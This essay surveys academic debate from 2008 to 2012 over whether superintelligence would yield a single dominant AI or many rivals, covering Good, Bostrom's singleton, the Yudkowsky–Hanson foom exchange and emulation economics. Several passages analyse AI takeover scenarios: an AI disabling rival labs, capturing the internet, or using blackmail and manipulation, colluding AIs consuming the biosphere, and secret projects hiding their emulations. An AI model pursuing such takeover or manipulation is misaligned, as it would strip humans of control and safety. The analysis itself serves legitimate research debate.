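# One dominant AI or many: how academic writing on superintelligence handled the question, 2008 to 2012

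## What "one system or many" means, and where the question stood before 2008

In academic writing on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), superintelligence means intelligence far above that of the most capable humans. Writers who think machines may reach it have long differed over what the world would look like afterwards. Some picture a single system in control of the future, while others picture a large population of AIs, perhaps including software copies of human brains, that trade and compete much as firms and people do now. Between 2008 and 2012 the subject moved from websites and popular books into scholarly volumes and journals, where writers often assumed one picture or the other without argument.

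### Good's argument and the word "first"

Most of these authors began from a short argument by the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

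"Intelligence explosion" still has roughly that meaning, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The philosopher David Chalmers brought the argument to a wider academic public with *The Singularity* (2010), which uses "singularity" for the same thing. The paper defines superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom left open how anyone would build such an intellect, and neither definition requires that there be only one.

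Good's argument is about the first ultraintelligent machine, and it doesn't imply that the first will be the only one. Its steps hold whether the machine designs one successor and then stops running, designs ten thousand successors, or is followed a month later by a rival laboratory's machine. Concluding that there will be only one requires two further premises: that the first machine gains a lead nobody can close in time, and that the machine or its owners use the lead to stop everyone else. Good supplied neither, though Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist outside academia, argued in 2008 for something close to the first premise, under the name "first-mover effect". Good used the plural when he wrote about later machines, which he expected "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

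Chalmers ends his quotation from Good at the words about the last invention. Good's full sentence, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, adds that the conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition concerns human power over the machine and doesn't address how many machines there would be.

Good had discussed the number of machines in a popular essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which appeared while he was giving the talks on which his 1965 article was based. He reasoned that it would be economical for machines to communicate with one another so as to act as a single machine. They would have an advantage over human committees, whose members must rely on speech, which is slow. With tight enough communication, Good wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine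 or several".

Good still thought the number mattered. He believed that sooner or later there should be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. But he then gave a Cold War example that weakened this worry. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably" decide to join into one. He called this a possible route to world government. His guess for the date was 1978.

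Good's "presumably" is a large assumption. Two machines with the same goal would have an obvious reason to merge. Two machines that served hostile governments might not, because each would have to accept a merged machine that pursued a goal other than its own. Good gave no argument on this point, and later authors disagreed about a similar one. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". That report described many machines sharing one aim.

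Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine that would replace it. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Capability rises either way, but self-improvement involves one machine throughout, whereas designing successors creates a new opportunity for goals to change with each generation and may leave old and new machines existing side by side.

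Copying makes the number of systems even less fixed. Bostrom pointed out in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that an artificial intelligence is software, so anyone with the hardware to store it can copy it quickly and easily. The same is true of an emulation, or upload, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, technicians would scan a brain at the level of its neurons or finer and reproduce its algorithmic structure on a computer, preserving the person's memory and personality. Whoever has one digital mind can soon have as many as the available computers will hold. A human population, by contrast, takes decades to double and has to raise and educate each new member, who develops a distinct character.

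### Bostrom's singleton

Later authors most often called the "one" side of the question a "singleton", which in set theory means a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note that the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed in 2006, applied the word to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

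This definition concerns control and does not mention machines. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. An upload would also qualify if it became superintelligent through enhancement and then achieved world domination.

The agency can also be diffuse. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them as one agency, and so as a singleton. A moral code that requires its followers to favour one another could also produce a singleton. Once enough agents follow the code and can detect breaches, the rest do better by joining, and the code may become universal. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across all of world society, the result is a singleton without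 a leader.

A million programs that share one goal can therefore be a singleton if together they have the two powers. If human governments could still shut the programs down at will, those governments would hold the supremacy.

A singleton may contain many agents who pursue quite different goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. Bostrom also describes a singleton that its inhabitants would hardly notice in daily life, a machine that only enforces certain background conditions, such as a guarantee of security. A government of the whole Earth would stop being a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

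A multipolar outcome is a world in which several powerful agents with different goals coexist and none controls the rest. The phrase became common later, but Bostrom had already written of "a multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers" in the 2005 note. In 2009, answering *What Will Change Everything?*, the website Edge's annual question to scientists and thinkers, he contrasted a transition to superintelligence that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is "more gradual and multi-polar". The pairing is natural because a fast rise gives rivals less time to catch up, but the speed of the transition does not determine how many powerful agents remain. A slow transition may still end in a singleton, by treaty or by conquest, and a fast one may happen in several places at once.

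Bostrom thought that a good singleton would be worth having because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. One is arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. Another is a race to colonise space that uses up resources along the way, an outcome the economist Robin Hanson had derived in a 1998 model. A third is evolution among competing agents towards forms of life that nobody would choose. Bostrom wrote that there is no firm reason to suppose that selection always leads somewhere desirable, and a singleton could change which traits selection favours.

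Bostrom weighed this against the risk that the one agency turns out badly. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and reformers at home can point to working examples abroad. A bad singleton would have none of these corrections, and Bostrom thought that improved surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanently stable. If he was right, a multipolar world could still become a singleton but might then be unable to change back.

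Bostrom considered the singleton hypothesis, the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, "more likely true than not". His main historical evidence was the trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This is thin support for the last step. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, but it has neither of the two powers in Bostrom's definition over any of its larger members. His other argument, which does not depend on the trend, was that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular manufacturing could use it to keep others from catching up. That is the second of the premises missing from Good's argument, though Bostrom stated it only as a possibility and did not say how likely such a lead was. The hypothesis has no date, so one can accept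 it and still expect a long period in which many AIs compete.

### Three questions and three cases

"One or many" can refer to at least three questions: how many systems exist, how many independent sets of goals they serve, and whether humans keep any power. Writers in this period often answered one of these and then went on as if they had answered the others.

Three imaginary worlds show how much the answers can differ. In each, the machines are superintelligent and together could overpower all human institutions.

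| World | Systems | Independent sets of goals | Do humans keep power? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One machine | 1 | 1 | Only if its goals provide for it |
| A million copies with one goal | 1,000,000 | 1 | Only if the shared goal provides for it |
| A thousand rival AIs | 1,000 | 1,000 | Open: it depends on the rivals' goals and on how they deal with one another |

The first two worlds differ only in the first column, by a factor of a million. For a human trying to predict what will happen next, they are nearly the same. A million copies can do more work than one and survive the loss of any one computer, but a human would still have no second party to turn to for help against the first. Both worlds are singletons by Bostrom's definition.

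"One goal" has to mean one state of the world that every copy wants. If each copy wants its own survival or wealth, a million copies have a million goals, even if they would all describe them in the same words. Copies with the same character may therefore still fight over the same computers. This is a real difficulty for emulations of human beings, who generally care about themselves.

The third of these worlds is multipolar as it stands, but it would become a singleton if its thousand AIs were put under an enforcement body that none of them could defy. The AIs would still have a thousand different goals, so the number of goals in a society doesn't determine whether a single authority controls it.

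The human column is hardest to fill in for the third world, where inferring human power from the number of AIs is also most misleading. Rivals that balance one another may leave room for humans, because they could find it useful to respect property and contracts in general, and humans could hold some of both. But a thousand AIs that are indifferent to humans might compete for land and energy without leaving them any, and rivalry gives the AIs no reason to stop. Nor does having only one machine mean that humans are powerless. Good's oracle under the United Nations is one machine with one set of goals, and humans command it. Power is also distinct from welfare, since a benevolent machine could keep people comfortable while they decided nothing.

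### Who wrote in 2008 to 2012, and where

Before 2008 most of this discussion took place outside universities. Chalmers lists internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. He names Bostrom, Hanson and the roboticist Hans Moravec among the few academic exceptions. He suspected that other academics had stayed away because the subject seemed speculative.

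Much of the change took place in four venues. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, which includes Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. In 2012 Springer published the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* ran papers on uploading and digital minds. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's paper in 2010 and two special issues of commentaries on it in 2012. Other contributions appeared on blogs and as institute reports.

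The symposium was the largest of these exchanges. Awret (2012), its guest editor, recalled in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on it at a consciousness conference in Tucson, and that he then invited comments from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, biologists and others. Hanson and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel all contributed. In his response, *The singularity*, Chalmers (2012) thanked the writers of 26 contributions. Awret's introduction follows the three parts of Chalmers's paper, which cover how likely a singularity is, how to negotiate it, and what place humans would have afterwards, with uploading as the main topic of the third. None of these headings is about how many systems there would be or whose goals they would serve, and the commentators' views on those questions are scattered through articles about other things.

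## Yudkowsky's first-mover argument and Hanson's objection, 2008

Yudkowsky described a first-mover effect in his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that the future of intelligent life from Earth might depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some key threshold of intelligence. Hanson disputed the idea with him in blog posts in late 2008, later republished as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.) Both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, but they disagreed about whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

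### The first-mover effect

In his chapter, Yudkowsky names two assumptions behind the first-mover effect. The first is that if the first AI past the threshold is unfriendly, it can wipe out the human species. The second is that if it is a Friendly AI, it can stop a hostile AI from coming into existence or doing harm, or find some other way to secure humanity's future. A Friendly AI is one designed to have goals that are good for humans and to keep those goals as it improves itself.

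These assumptions require different abilities. Destroying humanity might take one successful attack, while protecting it means monitoring every laboratory that could build another AI, for as long as people can build them. Yudkowsky considered a world in which an AI can destroy humanity but no AI can stop researchers from making more of them. In that world, each new AI is another risk, and eventually one destroys humanity. He thought this balance of abilities was unlikely, but that humanity was doomed if it held.

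The chapter has three examples of a first-mover effect, each with its own threshold:

- An AI's self-improvement becomes self-sustaining and takes it to superintelligence within weeks or less. AI projects are so few that no other gets this far before the first AI can overcome all opposition.
- AI-1 solves protein folding three days before AI-2 and has nanotechnology six hours before AI-2. With fast machinery of its own, AI-1 can potentially disable its rival's research before it bears fruit. The threshold here is rapid infrastructure.
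- The first AI to absorb the internet keeps it out of the hands of other AIs. It then halts or slows rival projects through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or skill at manipulating people. The threshold is the capture of a resource of which there is only one.

The example with two AIs needs by far the shortest lead. It is also the most awkward example for predicting a single system, because two exist for some days and one is left only if AI-1 attacks and wins. Six hours is enough if AI-1 can find AI-2 and all its copies, reach the computers they run on, and disable them. AI-2 is nearly as capable and would have good reason to expect an attack, so it might hide, strike back or offer a deal. Yudkowsky hedged the claim with "potentially" and gave no probability for it.

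Yudkowsky's historical example was the human species. Chimpanzees are very close relatives, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they got there a little earlier, and no other species is now a serious contender.

The first-mover effect is convenient because only one team has to get Friendly AI right, and nobody has to persuade every other laboratory in the world. But it is also frightening, because that team has to succeed at the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky preferred to prepare for this case and, if no sharp jump in intelligence came, to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly. He also described an easier world, in which human institutions can reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the Friendly ones power that people can take back.

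### Why a threshold

Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump more likely than a gradual rise, though he declined to give a narrow estimate. He compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, the neutrons it releases cause on average *k* further atoms to split. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago withdrew the last control rod from a pile of graphite and uranium, *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity began to double every two minutes. If *k* had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. For an AI, *k* would be roughly the number of further self-improvements that one self-improvement sets off.

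Yudkowsky acknowledged that for most programs that improve programs, the ratio of each gain to the one before is well below 1. An optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into faster machine code, can be run on itself. Suppose that this makes it 20% faster, and that the extra speed lets it find a little more on the next pass. The gains are then 20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on, each a fifth of the one before, and never total more than 25%. Yudkowsky's more interesting example was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules, and it won a war game championship against human players, but it too eventually stopped improving.

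The fission comparison makes it plausible that a small change in an AI's design could have a very large effect, but it doesn't show that *k* would exceed 1 for any real AI, or that growth would then be fast. At *k* = 1.0006, a quantity takes about 1,155 generations to double. In Fermi's pile that took two minutes, or about a tenth of a second per generation. If each round of an AI's self-improvement took a month, doubling at the same *k* would take 96 years. The argument for rapid growth within weeks or less therefore requires either *k* well above 1 or very short rounds, and in 2008 nobody had data on either. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, still listed the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, among the open questions.

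### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson also expected growth far faster than today's, but he based this on economic history. *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, divides the past into eras in which the human population or economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. During about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million. That is between eight and nine doublings, each taking nearly a quarter of a million years. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years. Growth sped up some 250 times with farming and 60 times with industry.

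If a third jump were of similar size, the new doubling time would be 15 years divided by between 60 and 250, or three weeks to three months. Hanson instead writes "from a week to a month", probably because he started from a different doubling time. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes him as estimating that the move to industry is still under way and heading for a doubling time of about six years. Dividing six years by the same factors gives a range of nine days to five weeks.

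Hanson later used rounder doubling times of 100,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry. With these figures, growth sped up 100-fold and then 67-fold, and a similar jump would make the next doubling time two to three months. The differences between these forecasts don't matter much here, since all of them imply growth far faster than today's.

The evidence is thin, as Hanson partly acknowledged. It consists of two jumps, or perhaps four if the growth of animal brains and of the universe count as earlier eras. The forager figure comes from two population estimates and the assumption that growth between them was steady. Hanson argued in his defence that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we see. He told Yudkowsky that he saw a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

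Hanson's forecast is about the whole economy. A tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, so even a large improvement in one part usually does little for the whole. Most small gains come from the many people who build and use a thing, and fewer come from research laboratories. An economy is a system of such systems, so it ought to improve more smoothly than any of them, and Hanson pointed out that no single technology had much visible effect on world output between 1950 and 2003. He reasoned that the next jump had to come from something that affects nearly everything. He ruled out nanotechnology because it would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which he put at under 10% of American output. Machines that could replace human labour would have a broad enough effect, since wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and he thought emulations were the most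 likely machines to do this.

Machines that do most mental work as well as people would be enough for fast growth in this sense, because their numbers can grow much faster than a human population. No machine has to be more intelligent than a person, and no single machine has to lead. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson mentioned people who imagine a single machine going through a series of innovations unnoticed within a week and then taking over the world. He listed this among the scenarios he found interesting but unlikely to happen soon.

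### UberTool

Hanson began the blog debate on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them over many rounds. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main advances to itself. It intends to stay hidden until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

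Hanson's nearest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that the team had failed for lack of a few insights. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should fear a takeover by a small team of AIs if nobody would have feared one by Engelbart's team.

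Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of intellectual work a computer could help with. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but thinking of good ones happens in the brain, which Engelbart couldn't change. So an expected gain of 20% might be only 2%.

His other explanation is that a company that makes only 1% of the technical progress it uses, and gets the rest from outside, gains very little from becoming better at research. If its own researchers become 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. If it made all of its own progress, it would speed up by the full 50%, and that gain could help produce the next one. By this reasoning, only a project that does nearly all the relevant work itself can have a local takeoff, which is a rise in capability that happens inside one project or system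 and is not shared with the wider economy. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might be such a project, since it would mainly be improving its own mind.

This is a fair answer to the Engelbart example, but it requires defending a different claim, that an AI project could get from 1% to nearly 100% while the rest of the world is also working on AI. Hanson could ask how that would happen, and much of his exchange with Yudkowsky in the following weeks was about that question.

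### Leaks

Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a race will outdo the others. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when winning one round helps with the next. It is narrower when competitors buy from each other, share standards, or learn about each other's work. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort.

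Hanson argued that the size of a first mover's lead depends most on how easily its innovations leak to others. Early life seems to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, and humans left other animals far behind, but the first farmers and the first industrial nations had much smaller leads. Hanson explained that a useful mutation in early humans could not spread to chimpanzees, because genes hardly ever cross between species, whereas a farmer or a manufacturer could copy a neighbour. He gave the same reply to Yudkowsky's example of humans as first movers. Differences in culture and language slow the spread of innovations among people, but have never stopped it for long.

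Yudkowsky replied that an AI's advances would mostly be changes to its own mind, and that nobody can install an improved algorithm in a human cortex. Hanson's objection applied even if this was true. He asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would not use them for trade instead of war. He called this the key point and said he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue it clearly.

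Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in these weeks in a comment he described as a quick preview. He argued that AIs with different architectures would find it hard to trade improvements, that existing AI projects shared very little of what their systems had learned, and that a single insight might put one project well ahead. He added that even if many unfriendly AIs did share their improvements and rise together, they could compromise with each other and use up the biosphere with no regard for humans. Whether improvements leak between AIs is therefore less decisive than Hanson took it to be, because in that case leaks would prevent a first mover without saving anyone.

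But that point is about whether humans keep any power, and Hanson was arguing about whether one system would pull ahead of all the others.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Hanson thought that people who picture a local takeoff overrate self-sufficiency in general. He reprinted parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", in which he compared such visions with self-sufficient space colonies and factories in a box. Human ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and he suspected that modern people haven't fully come to terms with their dependence on a worldwide division of labour. A small group can take over the world by its own research only if progress in its field depends on nothing outside the field and is enough by itself for a takeover. Hanson knew of no technology that met both conditions.

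Yudkowsky imagined a world in which a factory that builds things atom by atom could make its own solar cells and parts, so its owner would need few suppliers. If the owner also had emulated researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, it would need few outside scientists. If one country had working emulations a day before anyone else, they would do more than a year of thinking in the first hour and might raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. They would then do more than ten years of thinking in the next hour. Even a 50-minute lead at the initial speed would be worth nearly a year of research. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in the details of this world, and he granted that it need not arise if emulations came while computers were still slow. He wanted to show that races become less stable as competitors take over more of their own supply chains.

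Hanson answered that automation does not imply self-sufficiency, since a fully automatic factory may still buy parts from another that specialises in them. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample, which he admitted proved nothing. An ordinary computer does most of its work on its own processors, even though sending data to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing.

To explain why an AI that could trade would choose to fight, Yudkowsky compared two options for an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead. Sharing technology was worth 10 units to the AI, and taking over the universe was worth 1,000. With these numbers, the AI would attempt a takeover even if it had only a 2% chance of success and got nothing when it failed, since 2% of 1,000 is 20, twice the value of sharing. But Yudkowsky had assumed the decisive lead, and with it that nobody could punish the attempt. The options would have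 different values for an AI with strong rivals, or for one that cares little for resources beyond a certain amount.

Hanson objected to talk of total war. He argued that any new technology looks like a total war to people who believe their opponents see it as one, and he feared that such talk would bring the war about. Yudkowsky replied by dividing technologies into three kinds, according to how much sharing advances can do to prevent domination. With the first, nobody can dominate even if nobody shares. With the second, the leader will dominate if competitors keep their advances secret, but not if they trade them. With the third and most dangerous, even a leader who has shared everything so far can make one more discovery and have the option of taking over. Hanson's worry about self-fulfilling prophecies applies to the second kind. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the second kind and AI in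 the third.

### Shulman's model

Carl Shulman wrote two guest posts for the debate, both about emulations. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" he described how a lead could grow. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, a project can copy the experts it has instead of searching for scarce new ones, and the only limit is the supply of computers.

He used three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing power the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as *s* rises. The project then has *h* × *e* researchers at work, and each adds one researcher-year per year:

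ds/dt = h · e(s)

If *e* is proportional to *s*, knowledge doubles at a steady pace, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *e* rises more slowly than *s*, and less time if *e* rises faster. Shulman wrote that steady doubling needs a different function *e* for every value of *h*, but this is true only if the doubling time is also fixed. His main point does not depend on that claim. He argued that a project that had made slow progress with thousands of people could speed up a great deal if it suddenly got a large share of a country's computers. The size of the speedup depends on the shape of *e*, which he had no data on.

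Shulman suggested several ways to get the computers. A government could hand over its server farms. A private project might sell music, games and books made by fast emulations without revealing the source of the work, or make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. But he thought it absurd to expect a government that understood the technology to leave it in private hands.

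Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Suppose a project can run an engineer for $1 an hour and rent it out for $100. Using the engineer for its own research costs the project that $1 plus the $99 of profit it gives up, which is the same $100 an hour a rival would pay to rent the engineer. James Miller, another guest contributor, added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever money it needed.

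This argument holds if the project rents its engineers out. Shulman replied that it wouldn't, because selling the technology would soon end its monopoly, while keeping the technology to itself for a while would make it far more valuable. A rival would then have to keep hiring humans at $100. The rental price would also fall if the project offered millions of engineers at once, so it would give up less profit on each one by not renting them out. Whether the leader would share depends on secrecy, property rights and what governments would do, as well as on economics.

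### What a six-month lead is worth

Shulman later asked Hanson for the probability that a secret government project with a six-month lead in emulations would succeed if it tried to set up a singleton. Hanson gave no number and said that Shulman had not yet made his model of a takeover convincing.

A six-month lead might matter much more than it used to because capability could grow much faster. If capability doubles every 15 years, six months is a thirtieth of a doubling, and the leader is ahead by about 2%. With a doubling every two months, the same lead amounts to three doublings, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of 8.

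| Capability doubles every | Six months ahead means | Lead needed for a factor of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 2% more capability | 45 years |
| 3 months | 4 times as much | 9 months |
| 2 months | 8 times as much | 6 months |
| 1 month | 64 times as much | 3 months |

The factor of 8 in this table assumes that the followers have to repeat the leader's work themselves and always stay six months behind, so the table isn't evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. If they can buy, copy or steal each improvement a week after the leader makes it, the six-month head start hardly matters, because with a two-month doubling time the leader is only about 8% ahead.

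A leader's advantage depends on how long its improvements take to spread, relative to the economy's doubling time. An economy that doubles every two months grows 90 times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years. If improvements also spread 90 times as fast, a delay of six months becomes two days, and the leader is still ahead by 2%. Hanson's forecast is therefore compatible with many competitors as long as copying and trade speed up along with everything else. Some copying and trade might, since software can be sent across the world in seconds. Patent courts, export rules and human spies probably would not, and a project that never sells its software gives others less to copy.

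The leader's starting size matters too. A project with a thousandth of the world's capability needs about ten doublings to match the rest of the world combined, even if nobody else grows. At Hanson's pace of one doubling every two months, that takes 20 months, which is a long time to keep a secret or avoid government interference. To do it in a week, the project would have to double every 17 hours. Unless it can win by capturing something the others can't do without, Yudkowsky's first mover therefore needs growth that is far faster than Hanson's eras suggest and that stays inside one project.

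### What they conceded and what they asked for

Both sides conceded some points. Yudkowsky said that his view supported only loose, qualitative conclusions, and that it had never occurred to him that it should predict growth rates. He accepted that computing had spread without giving any country a lasting lead, and that nanotechnology might do the same. He also withdrew his claim that economists treat innovation as coming from outside their models, after Hanson and a reader pointed him to the literature on the subject.

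Hanson allowed that some innovations in the deep past had let one competitor displace all others. He also granted that a group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last breakthrough in emulation when computers were already cheap. If the group believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. This scenario is close to Shulman's. Hanson still gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

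Hanson and Yudkowsky asked each other for different kinds of evidence. Hanson wanted an analysis as detailed as those in the economics of growth, using concepts that other researchers had already tested on other cases. He also wanted it to explain what would keep an AI's innovations from spreading. Yudkowsky wanted to know what had caused the earlier jumps and whether the same causes were still at work. He argued that a trend which depends on human engineers thinking at human speed is a poor guide to what happens once the engineers think a million times faster.

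That objection works well against Hanson's dates and doubling times but less well against his point about leaks, because if one project's engineers became faster, engineers in all the others could too.

Yudkowsky also asked what Hanson would do if the world turned out to be winner-take-all, and he answered the reverse question himself. If minds could not improve fast enough for one to take over, he would want emulations to set up a common constitution, enforced by the computers they ran on and controlled by majority vote. He shared Bostrom's fear of arms races and a wasteful race for space, so he wanted something close to a singleton even if he was wrong about the first mover.

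## Emulated minds as rivals and as teams of copies, 2008 to 2010

Hanson and Yudkowsky found it hard to settle anything about AIs designed from scratch, partly because nobody knew what such a machine would want. Emulations involve fewer unknowns. A working copy of a lawyer's brain would have a lawyer's skills and roughly a lawyer's motives, so a writer can use ordinary economics and psychology to predict how it would respond to a wage, a loan or a threat. This is probably why the period's most detailed accounts of many digital minds are about emulations. Hanson described them as rival workers. By 2010 Shulman had argued from much the same premises that the rivals would form groups, which might end up as one power.

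### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to copy a brain before they learned to design a mind. He compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. He restated the economics in 2008 in his IEEE Spectrum article and a conference paper, *Economics of brain emulation*.

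His main example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn. If wages are high enough, the copy could even start life owing the price of its own computer and repay it from its salary. Many emulations might refuse such a life, but those who accept it will keep making copies until the wage falls to the least they will work for. Many of the original lawyers would then be out of work even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of one person.

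In a later interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said the wage has to cover the rent and running cost of the computer. He said it also has to cover the cost of training one emulation for the job, divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of work.

In an invented example, clients spend $10 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and 100,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. Running one emulated lawyer costs $4,950 a year. Training the best one costs $1 billion, and her copies can use the training for ten years. The table leaves out the extra payment for competition.

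| Emulated lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Yearly cost of one copy, with its share of the training | Left over per copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $5,950 | $94,050 |
| 500,000 | $20,000 | $5,150 | $14,850 |
| 2,000,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

Copying stops at two million lawyers, when one more copy would no longer pay for itself. Clients now get 20 times as much legal work for the same money, and nearly all of that money goes to the owners of computers. A human lawyer who wanted to compete would have to live on $5,000 a year.

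The example also shows why the minds might descend from very few people. A rival group that paid for its own training but had only 1,000 copies at work would need $104,950 a year for each of them. In 2008 Hanson imagined a world made up mainly of a few very docile humans, each copied trillions of times. He wrote of winner-take-all effects, but the winner he had in mind was the person whom investors choose to copy, who need not have any power over the rest of the world.

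Hanson didn't regard falling wages as a disaster, because he expected total wealth to rise quickly and thought people who owned part of it, such as land or shares, could live well without working. He also thought a violent takeover unlikely as long as emulations lived and traded among ordinary people. He wrote that short people don't murder tall people in their sleep, partly because those who joined in would have to wonder which group would be next. He expected more danger if governments kept emulations apart or treated them as property.

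He left open how copies would treat each other. Some families of copies might be very loyal, and others "might fight constantly". He thought a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest, and claimed that identical twins differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. But he also suggested that some families might decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their price up.

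With the invented figures, a family that had no equally skilled rivals and stopped at 100,000 copies would make about $9.4 billion a year, while unlimited copying would leave it with nothing. But any member who secretly made one more copy could gain about $95,000 a year. Hanson's forecast of low wages therefore assumes that copies can't keep agreements to limit copying. He acknowledged this in a footnote, specifying that there must be enough willing copiers to prevent a conspiracy.

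### What competition might remove

Once copying is the main way to reproduce, the values of the minds that copy themselves most successfully will spread. Hanson expected this to favour minds that value life even when it is hard, and that regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party. He also expected them to give up "frills" that don't help long-term productivity. Still, the emulations he described in 2008 would fall in love, gossip, make art and have fun.

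Bostrom was less confident that such things would last. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he pointed out that much of what people value, such as humour, play and art, takes time and resources. It may have survived among humans partly because it shows off qualities that are hard to fake. Minds that could prove their quality more easily, perhaps by letting others inspect them, might gain nothing from it. Bostrom also imagined emulations that replace their mental functions, one after another, with standard modules made by specialists, because these work better than their own. This could end in a highly productive economy in which nobody is conscious.

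A small cost can have a large effect if growth is fast. Suppose one lineage puts all its resources into growth, while another puts in nine-tenths and spends the rest on leisure. If growth is proportional to investment, the leisured lineage doubles 90 times while the all-work lineage doubles 100 times. Had they started out equal, the all-work lineage would now be 1,024 times as large. At one doubling a month, that takes a little over eight years. (These figures are also invented.)

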